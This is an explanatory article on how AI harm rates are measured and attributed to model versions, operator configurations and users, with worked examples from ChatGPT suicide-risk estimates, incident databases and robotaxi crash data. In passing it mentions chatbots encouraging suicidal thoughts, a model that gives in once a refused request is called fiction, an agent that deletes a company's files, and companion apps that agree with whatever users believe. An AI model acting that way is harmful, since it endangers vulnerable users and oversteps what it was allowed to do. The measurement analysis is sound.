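# Attributing AI harm rates to model versions, deployment cohorts and operator configurations

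## What is a harm rate, and what can it be a rate of?

A harm rate for an AI system is the number of harmful events that occur in its use over a stated period, divided by a measure of the opportunities for such events. An example is the share of a chatbot's conversations in one week in which it gave a user instructions for self-harm. Rates in epidemiology and road safety, such as crashes per million miles driven, have the same form.

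Every harm rate also has a *unit of attribution*, the thing whose rate it is. A harmful conversation involves a trained model, the product a developer built around it, perhaps a business that adapted the product, and a person with their own history. An analyst can attribute the rate to any of these, and the choice affects both the number and what people can do with it.

### Events and exposure

A *harm event* is one occurrence of a defined harm, or of a defined model behaviour that can lead to harm. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in users, conversations, messages, tasks or miles. The harm rate is the number of harm events in a stated period divided by the exposure in that period.

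A count of harms is very hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) considers a year in which reported AI harms double. The cause could be more frequent failures, more reporting, better detection or twice as much deployment, and the count would look the same in all four cases. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) treats exposure as part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, rather than as a correction to apply afterwards. A car that drives more miles, or drives them in harder conditions, has more chances to crash, so choosing a denominator is part of deciding what to measure.

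*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for stating that question in full: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur per period? Its worked example takes conversations in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asks in how many of them per year the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Replacing "conversations" with "users", or "US users" with "teenagers", gives a different but equally valid rate for the same harm.

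Choosing a denominator is particularly awkward in medicine. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output the system generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital records 10 adverse outcomes in 1,000 encounters, with 5 AI-assisted decisions and 200 outputs per encounter. The same 10 outcomes then give a rate of 1 in 100 encounters, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 20,000 outputs. In Santoro's view, each denominator also implies a different theory of who is responsible.

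### Outputs, people and potential

The numerator also needs defining, because writers use "harm" for at least three different things. A *harmful output* is something the system produced, such as a dangerous drug dose. A *harmed person* is someone who ended up worse off. A harmful output doesn't always harm someone, because the user may never read the dose or may know it is wrong. The third meaning is *potential for harm*, which a situation can have before anything has gone wrong.

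The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that is only potentially harmful.

Researchers who work from chat transcripts mostly see the potential for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which the AI model Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Transcripts seldom show what a user's values are, which makes it hard to tell whether the user acted against them. The researchers therefore mainly rated potential, which they compared to the position of a doctor, whose expertise and control over prescriptions create an opening for harm whether or not the doctor abuses it. They also looked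 for signs that harm had followed, such as a user returning to express regret. But a user who regrets taking the advice may never come back to say so, so the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that all went well.

Even when analysts agree to count harmed people, they can end up counting something else. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, gives one record to each advisory, malware campaign or victim event, regardless of the number of victims. One harmed person can also correspond to many outputs. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist", in an exchange that runs to nearly 1,800 pages. This case is one death in a count of people but an unknown number of good and bad replies in a count of messages, and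 neither count can establish whether the chatbot contributed.

### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot's *weights* are the numbers that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model turns input into output. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights. Given the same input, a model version assigns essentially the same probability to each possible reply every time, but the reply can vary because products usually draw it at random.

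Two people who both say they are using ChatGPT could be using different model versions, because a product name can cover more than one. OpenAI ran two successive versions of its default model under the name GPT-5 Instant, one dated 15 August 2025 and one launched on 3 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate test results for each. In May 2026 the company replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), it was not yet clear when the ChatGPT feature built into Apple's devices would switch.

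The developer's product includes more than the model's weights, and much of it can change without retraining the model. One component is the router, which decides which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model takes over. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, paying users could get it only through this kind of fallback. Heavy users therefore receive a different mix of versions from light users, and may not know it. Routing can also depend on risk. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

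Memory and filters are also part of the product. With memory, past chats and files feed into new replies, so two users who ask the same question give the model different inputs. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, a separate small model scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. Anthropic could change that filter's sensitivity without changing Claude's weights. Products can also differ by user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections.

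The *operator* is the business or person who deploys a developer's model in a product or service. The *operator configuration* is what the operator sets around the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts), tools, permissions, filters, a persona and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because the operator chooses it, but it is further training that changes the weights and so strictly makes a new version. For ChatGPT and Claude.ai, the developer is also the operator.

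Operators can change some model behaviours more than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, has a small set of hard rules that operators and users cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. If models follow these rules reliably, harms covered by the hard rules should vary less between operators than harms covered by the defaults. Anthropic ran its evaluations of conversations about suicide and self-harm without Claude's system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Those results describe the model version alone, whereas people on Claude.ai use that version with the system prompt.

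The user is outside this system and brings an age, a purpose and a state of mind. The same version in the same configuration may help one person debug a spreadsheet and talk to another during a crisis. Users also change with time and habit, which is a reason to follow a *deployment cohort*, a group of users or installations that began using the same system in the same period. Each user has conversations made up of messages. Earlier messages become part of the input for later ones, so a conversation can go wrong in a way that could not be predicted from its opening message.

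Anthropic's results show how much the choice between messages and conversations can matter. On single messages that involved clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7%. In simulated conversations of several turns, the figures were 86% and 78%. The two tests used different prompts of varying severity, so length alone does not explain the drop. Still, someone choosing between the models would see almost no difference on single messages but an eight-point gap in conversations.

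### One week of ChatGPT, counted two ways

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are a well-known example of how the denominator changes a harm rate. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

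That factor of three reflects a change in the definition of the event as well as in the denominator. The message figure includes implicit signs, and it counts thoughts of suicide as well as plans. Under a single definition the gap would probably be wider, because the narrower definition would lower the message figure and the broader one would raise the user figure.

For two other categories OpenAI kept the definition the same, which isolates the effect of the denominator.

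| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent (definitions differ) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users affected is roughly seven times the share of messages for psychosis or mania and five times for emotional attachment, though rounding makes both ratios imprecise. The shares differ because a user counts in full after one qualifying conversation, while most of that user's messages may concern something else. If a million users each send 50 messages in a week, 700 users and 5,000 of the 50 million messages would show signs of psychosis or mania, which is about seven messages per affected user. The denominator can also change which problem looks more common. Suicidal signs and emotional attachment affect equal shares of users,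 but suicidal signs appear in more messages.

The rate also depends on the period it covers. In a stable population of users, a share of 0.15% every week could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people are counted each week, to 7.8%, if nobody is counted in more than one week.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the 0.15% to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week and got 1.2 million. In August 2026 NPR applied it to 900 million users and got 1.35 million, which is correct only if the share had not changed in ten months. OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

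OpenAI accepts some false alarms in detection in order to catch a useful fraction of real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless messages would produce a figure of 0.05% even if there were no real cases.

Above all, these figures measure how often risky situations arise. The event is something a user expressed, and people in distress would exist without ChatGPT. A rate of harm to users needs two more quantities:

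harmed users ÷ all users = (share in a risky situation) × (share of those who get a bad reply) × (share of those whom the reply harms)

OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate of the first term on the right. For the second term, the company published an estimate that undesired replies fell by 65% after its updates, but it did not publish their absolute level in real use. Estimating the third term would require comparing people who got such replies with similar people who did not, and a full account would also have to subtract any harm the chatbot prevented.

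It is easy to assign a number to the wrong term of a harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts. The model estimated the total at 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for almost the whole increase. One of them is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation, so the tally counted people in distress as chatbot failures. Mengesha and colleagues considered the totals unrepresentative and based their main estimate on other data.

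### Whose rate is it?

The layer a harm rate should be attributed to depends on how the rate will be used. A developer comparing two versions wants the effect of the weights, with users and configuration held equal. A hospital about to install an assistant has little use for that number, because it needs to predict what will happen with its own prompt, tools and patients. An engineer fixing a problem has to find the layer where a change would lower the rate, which might be the training, the router or one line of a system prompt. Courts and regulators care about who controlled that layer and could have acted. These purposes may call for different units of attribution even when the harm events are identical.

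## Why not attribute harm to single interactions?

A single interaction is the smallest unit to which harm can be attributed. It is a natural place to start an investigation because it has a date, a transcript and sometimes a known victim. There are three reasons not to stop there: one transcript shows that a failure can happen but not how often, the harm might have happened without the AI, and one case is not enough to distinguish a defect in the model version from an unusual user or operator configuration. All three apply to most harms that involve chatbots, but single cases still have more uses than one might expect.

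### Possibility and frequency

Because replies vary at random, the same input can produce a dangerous reply one time and a good one the next. Suppose one model version gives a dangerous reply in 1 in 100,000 conversations and another does so in 1 in a million. Over ten million conversations each, the worse version will produce about 100 dangerous replies and the better one about 10. The better version has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing none. A journalist could therefore expect to find an alarming transcript from either version, and finding one would be almost no evidence about which was safer. A collection of such transcripts would not help much more, because people share only the conversations that alarm them.

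A developer who has the full input can give it to the model again, perhaps 1,000 times, and count the bad replies. If 300 are bad, the original reply was not a rare accident, but 30% is the failure rate for that input only. The harm rate in real use also depends on how often users send similar inputs, which the developer cannot learn by replaying this one.

### Harm that might have happened anyway

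Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" some earlier event. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, apply this test to Juanita, a patient who took the cholesterol drug Lipitor for three years and then developed diabetes. Nobody doubts either fact, but whether the drug led to the diabetes is uncertain because it depends on what would have happened if she had not taken it. Nobody can observe that, and even describing the alternative involves choices, since she might have taken no Lipitor, half the dose, or the same dose for two years.

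A chatbot interaction could be compared with using no chatbot, the previous model version, or the same version with a different system prompt. The choice of comparison affects what the harm is attributed to. If a user would have come to the same harm with any version, but not without a chatbot, the harm is attributable to chatbots in general, not to the version they used.

Some harms can be traced to a single interaction. Höfler (2005) writes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that a single observation usually offers no objective way to tell what caused an outcome, but makes an exception for a bullet that investigators can match to a gun. Epidemiology has a similar exception for "signature diseases", which occur only after exposure to a particular agent. Tortini notes in *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) that the latest edition of the handbook on scientific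 evidence for US judges keeps this category. If an AI agent runs the command that deletes a company's files, the log similarly identifies the cause. Suicides, delusions and ruinous investments are harder to trace to a single interaction because they all happened long before chatbots existed.

### Version, configuration or user?

A single case involves one model version, one configuration and one user, so there is no variation that could separate their effects. The three may also have caused the harm together. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little phenylalanine, the same gene accounts for almost no cases. Likewise,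 a model version's tendency to flatter users might cause harm only under a certain persona prompt, or with users in a certain state of mind.

A harm that needs two causes can be attributed in full to each. Some lung cancers develop only because a person both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing either exposure would have prevented them, so these cases count in full towards both, and the shares for smoking and asbestos can add up to more than 100%. The same could happen if analysts separately calculated the shares of harms due to a model version and to an operator's prompt. Greenland and Robins regard dividing responsibility for such cases as a legal problem, not a scientific one.

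Outsiders often lack even basic facts about the system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that a reporter does not have from information that nobody can recover. Reporters often do not know the exact weights and configuration. These may also be impossible to recover if customers have modified the system, or if its logs recorded too little or were destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore not fill every gap.

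### Excess risk and the individual case

Comparing groups gets around part of the problem. Suppose that, in one year, 2 in 100,000 non-users of a chatbot and 3 in 100,000 users go to hospital in a mental-health crisis, and that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the risk. The *relative risk*, which is the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk, is 1.5. The *excess fraction* is the share of the users' cases that goes beyond the number expected without the chatbot:

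excess fraction = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

If 20 cases were expected among a million users and 30 occurred, ten would be excess cases, but the figures would not show which ten. All 30 patients may have had troubling conversations with the chatbot, including those who would have been hospitalized anyway.

The chance that the chatbot caused a given patient's crisis is the *probability of causation*. Greenland and Robins warn that the excess fraction does not in general equal this probability, so an excess fraction of one in three does not establish a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the crisis. The excess fraction counts only people who would otherwise have avoided the harm through the end of the study. It leaves out anyone who would have suffered the harm later in the study anyway but suffered it sooner because of the suspected cause.

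In one example, a group of veterans is exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 cases would have been expected. The radiation may have given leukaemia to six men and had no effect on the other 18, in which case it caused a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases that would have appeared after the study ended fell within it. In that case it contributed to all 24. Both explanations fit the same data, and telling them apart would require knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia, not a larger study.

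The gap can be as wide as possible. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies, and count deaths within 120 years of infection. Rabies killed all of them, yet its excess fraction is zero, because they would all have died by then anyway. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, warn that overlapping causes of this kind can make a true cause look harmless. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example as years of healthy life lost.

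Chatbots raise a further difficulty, because they may prevent some crises as well as cause others. At least three different accounts would fit the hospital example:

| What the chatbot did among a million users | Cases observed | Cases it contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Caused 10 new cases and affected nobody else | 30 | 10 |
| Caused 10 new cases and brought the other 20 forward | 30 | 30 |
| Caused 30 new cases and prevented the 20 expected ones | 30 | 30 |

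Dawid and Musio derive limits for the probability of causation, defined as the probability that the person would have escaped the harm altogether without the suspected cause. The lower limit is 1 − 1/relative risk, which here is one third. The upper limit is the share of non-users who stay well divided by the share of users who are harmed, capped at 1. For a rare harm it is always 1. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that such limits can shrink to a single value under further assumptions, including that the suspected cause never prevents the harm. That assumption is hard to defend for a product that directs some users to helplines.

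These limits describe a typical user, and facts about a particular person can change them. For example, a patient whose crisis began before the first conversation has a weaker claim than a typical user.

Group figures sometimes come close to showing what caused an individual case. Men who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, so the probability that smoking caused a given death among them is at least 90%. In a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder, which appears in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a US court held that a relative risk above two means a better than 50% chance that the vaccine caused a given person's disorder. That is correct if the groups are comparable. But a relative risk of 1.5 cannot show that an AI probably did not cause a given harm, because it is compatible with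 any probability of causation from one third to 1. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes treating this lower limit as the probability itself as one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and one that had found its way into precedents and legislation.

### Incidents and their variants

People who catalogue AI failures also run into the limits of single cases, because the same failures keep recurring. The AI Incident Database more than doubled in 2022, to slightly over 400 incidents, and its editors expected generative models to speed up the growth sharply. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. They wanted to collect many inputs that had led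 to harm so that developers could use them as safety tests.

Variants suit that purpose, but they make the number of incidents a poor numerator for a harm rate, because one incident might stand for a single bad translation or thousands of them.

The definition also requires knowledge that editors often don't have. To call one event a variant of another, an editor must judge that the two share a cause. Paeth and colleagues find that reports of crashes by the same model of car often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. An incident that lasts for months may involve several model versions. Paeth and colleagues also accept that it may be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

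They record the uncertainty and carry on, as investigators do in aviation and cybersecurity. Under one of the database's classification schemes, annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential, and keep the relevant passage of the report and their reasons so that later editors can raise or lower the confidence. A group of variants is therefore best read as a hypothesis about a shared cause, which a developer with access to the logs could test.

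### What single cases are good for

Some purposes do not need a rate. One transcript is enough to refute a claim that a model never gives instructions for making a weapon. It can also show how a failure happens, as when a model refuses a request twice and gives in when the user calls it fiction. An engineer can then replay the conversation without the operator's system prompt, or with the previous version, and see whether the failure goes away. The user's behavior cannot be rerun, but the AI's side of the conversation can be repeated, unlike most causes of disease. With complete logs and access to the old version, a developer can often tell from a single case whether the version or the configuration caused the failure, which an outsider cannot do. Checking that a repair has reduced harm among all users does require a rate.

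Evidence about mechanisms and evidence about rates also support each other. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes how this works in medicine. Toxicologists study how a substance does damage, epidemiologists study whether disease is more common among people exposed to it, and each group uses the other's findings to interpret its own. Dawid and Musio add that knowledge of mechanisms can narrow the limits on the probability of causation in an individual case.

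A severe event may justify action before anyone can calculate a rate. In March 2021 several countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after a few recipients developed blood clots. As Dawid and Musio recount, clots turned out to be less common among recipients than in the general population, and attention moved to a rare type that affects the veins of the brain. The following month the European Medicines Agency listed unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect. The problem was not visible in the rate for all clots, and investigators learned what to count from the details of individual cases. A developer can likewise suspend a feature after one alarming event. To decide whether to bring it back, the developer must weigh the remaining risk against the benefits users are losing, which usually requires a rate.

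Courts have to decide individual claims whether or not good harm rates exist. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes *general causation*, whether something can cause a disease, from *specific causation*, whether it did so in a particular person. More than three thousand women who sued Pfizer, alleging that its drug Lipitor had caused their diabetes, had to prove both. The court found no adequate proof of general causation at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, left the question open for 80 mg, and found specific causation unproven in the two test cases. It assessed general causation separately for each dose, much as a court might assess it separately for each configuration of a model version.

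Comparing harm rates is one of the main ways to answer the general question. On the specific question, Green and colleagues think inferring the cause of one person's harm from group studies goes beyond the limits of epidemiology, although courts do use such studies for this purpose. The transcript, the order of events and the person's history then provide much of the evidence. How much a court needs a rate depends on the harm. If an agent's log shows that it deleted the files, the link between the AI and the loss is already clear. If a user has died by suicide, the transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is hard to judge how much difference those words made without evidence from comparable people.

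## How can incident reports be turned into rates when exposure is unknown?

Outsiders usually learn about AI harms from incident reports: news stories, complaints and court filings that volunteers, researchers or regulators gather into databases. A database of this kind supplies a numerator, but for most AI systems nobody publishes the exposure to divide it by. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

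reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harm events reported

The table (with invented numbers) starts from a year with 20 reports and gives four ways to reach 40.

| | Conversations | Harm rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 200 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 40 |
| The system gets worse | 100 million | 2 in 100,000 | 2% | 40 |
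| Reporting improves | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Use quadruples and the system gets safer | 400 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2% | 40 |

In the last row, reports double even though the harm rate halves. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI runs the most widely used chatbot, so it could rank that high even if its products were safer than average.

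Exposure is hard to find for different reasons in different fields. Santoro regards driving as the one area of AI that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but calculating a rate requires the number of decisions that AI shapes, which employers do not have to disclose. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure, since an analyst could count the fake files, the people who see them or the settings in which one could do damage.

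### Which harms reach a database

The share of harm events reported is often the least known of the three quantities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the cases that reach each stage pass it, 1.6% get through all six. An easily missed rise in the pass rate at every stage, from 50% to 56%, would nearly double the number of reports.

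Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. An incident database will probably include a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral, but probably not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. A product that causes these harms could go years without an incident report.

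The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time, possibly in step with use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention to AI increases reporting just as use is growing, so incidents and use seem to rise together. Later, as the technology becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news. Counts that companies publish about their own platforms have a similar weakness, because they depend on how much the company invests in detection.

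Duplicate entries and general articles can also inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news coverage automatically, for American cases of chatbots and self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

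Surveys can sometimes be used to estimate the share of incidents that are reported. Between 2005 and 2017, surveys of American victims of mass-market fraud suggested that about 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Mengesha and colleagues note that this would mean about 20 victims for every complaint. But the surveys predate deepfake scams, whose victims may be more willing or less willing to report them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out more generally that the larger the unreported share, the wider the range of true trends that could underlie a reported trend.

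### Asking for a direction instead of a rate

Mengesha and colleagues get round some of these difficulties by asking only whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell between two periods. Dividing the identity for the later period by the identity for the earlier one gives:

growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in share reported

If the share of incidents reported stays the same, the last factor is 1 and drops out, even if that share is tiny and unknown. Because stable biases cancel in this way, a trend is easier to estimate than a level, but biases that grow with public attention still distort the trend.

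The method begins with a monitoring question in the four-part form described earlier. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for each period, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

- **Tier 1** is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
- **Tier 2** is an estimate pieced together from partial sources.
- **Tier 3** is a plausible range from experts.
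- **Tier 4** is abstention, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weakest input sets the confidence of the whole result. Incident databases mostly provide a floor, since true harm cannot be lower than the harm already on record. The two trends together then place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
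|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels describe directions only. A "mitigating" harm can be large and still growing, if use grows faster than the system improves.

Driverless cars offer good conditions for this method. US federal records contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. But the exposure estimate is less solid than Santoro's description of the field suggests. No source gave the industry's mileage for the whole of 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put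 the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5. The rate fell from 2024 in both cases, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

In three other cases Mengesha and colleagues abstain. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition, the available figures are a few documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies, with no data on how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, one industry report recorded 117 data breaches in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large firms probably reflects a change in who contributed data. For deepfake investment scams, as for most deliberate harms, attempts are hard to count because attackers do not disclose them and few people report the ones that fail.

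### The self-harm estimate, step by step

The main example in Mengesha and colleagues' paper compares how often chatbots mishandled US users' conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and in 2025.

No source counts chatbot conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so exposure has to be estimated. The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, keeps the roughly 18% who are in the US, and divides by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week. Applying that rate to each week and adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

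The harm estimate multiplies the number of conversations each month by the share of undesired replies, which is inferred from OpenAI's test results. That share is about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

harm per exposure in 2024 = 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60

harm per exposure in 2025 = 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33

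Harm grew 1.7-fold while exposure grew threefold, so harm per exposure fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier value. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.) Because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, the trajectory is "mitigating".

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues run a simulation. They assume that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, draw many random values within those limits, and classify every draw. Of these draws, 58.6% are mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

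On these assumptions, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method deliberately lowers the reported figure for a fall to 58.6% because some draws point in opposite directions, and moves the difference to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that harm per exposure fell. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although both estimates come from the same user numbers. If those numbers are 30% too high, both estimates are too, and their ratio does not change. Most of the real uncertainty about the ratio comes from the share of undesired replies.

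### How far to trust it

OpenAI measured that share on a *challenge set*, a fixed set of test conversations chosen because models are likely to fail on them. OpenAI states that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" (real use). The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high as counts of undesired responses in real use.

The ratio between the years would still be accurate if failures in ordinary conversations fell by the same proportion as failures on the challenge set, but they may not have. Suppose 5% of real conversations are as hard as the test cases, and the failure rate on these drops from 60% to 8%, while the other 95% fail 2% of the time in both years. The overall failure rate would fall from 4.9% to 2.3%, a reduction of about half, compared with 87% on the challenge set.

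OpenAI's other evidence is mixed. It estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% in real traffic, close to the 61% fall between its August and October versions on the challenge set. But when clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model. In Mengesha and colleagues' ratios, GPT-4o fails 60% of the time, which implies an 87% fall between the same two models. With the clinicians' figure instead, harm per exposure in 2025 would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of its 2024 level, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

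The estimate also applies one company's figures to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so this assumption matters more in 2025 than in 2024. If a third of the 2025 conversations were on other chatbots, and those chatbots had not improved, the ratio would be about 0.7. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and single out companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. A separate estimate for those apps might well show the opposite trend.

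The 0.15% is a share of weekly users, so the 4 million and 12 million are weekly counts of people in crisis, added up over the year. Because the calculation applies the same 0.15% to every week of both years, the tripling of exposure comes entirely from growth in chatbot use. The calculation could not show a change in how often users bring up suicide.

Yearly totals hide changes within 2025. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, the share of undesired replies fell from 60% in July to 8% in October, while the number of users grew by perhaps 30%. The monthly number of undesired replies would then have fallen by about four-fifths, yet the comparison of yearly totals shows harm rising. They list as a limitation that the method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change.

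There is still a reasonable case that ChatGPT's replies improved and that use grew quickly. The incident reports contributed almost nothing to it, because the lower bound they provide is far below the estimates. The direction of the result depends on one developer's tests of its own models.

### News reports against mandatory filings

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how well incident reports track harm from driverless cars. It compares 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage, with the collision reports that companies testing such cars in California must file with the state.

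The monthly counts in the two series are barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.12. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for slow coverage raises the correlation only to 0.20, which is not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once from the news reports and once from the filings. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, expresses the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

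kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Reporting bias does not explain all of this mismatch. The news series has no incidents in more than half of the months and at most four in any month. The filings include at least one collision every month, so the two classifications could not agree in any of the months without news incidents. The series also differ in coverage, since the news incidents come from several states and include Teslas under a driver's supervision, while the filings cover only tests in California. A larger and better matched set of news reports might match the filings more closely. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to infer trends from a few dozen news stories.

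News coverage can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. In October 2023 Cruise, then a large operator of robotaxis, suspended its service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions dropped to almost nothing in the state filings, but incidents in the news series rose over the following six months. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the news series would have seen no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

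The choice of numerator also affects the level of the rate. Dividing the news incidents by California's autonomous miles from December 2020 to November 2024 gives 1.67 per million miles, less than a fifth of the 9.4 that Mengesha and colleagues calculated for 2024 from federal crash filings. The gap does not measure under-reporting, because the periods, areas and definitions differ, but it shows that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its source.

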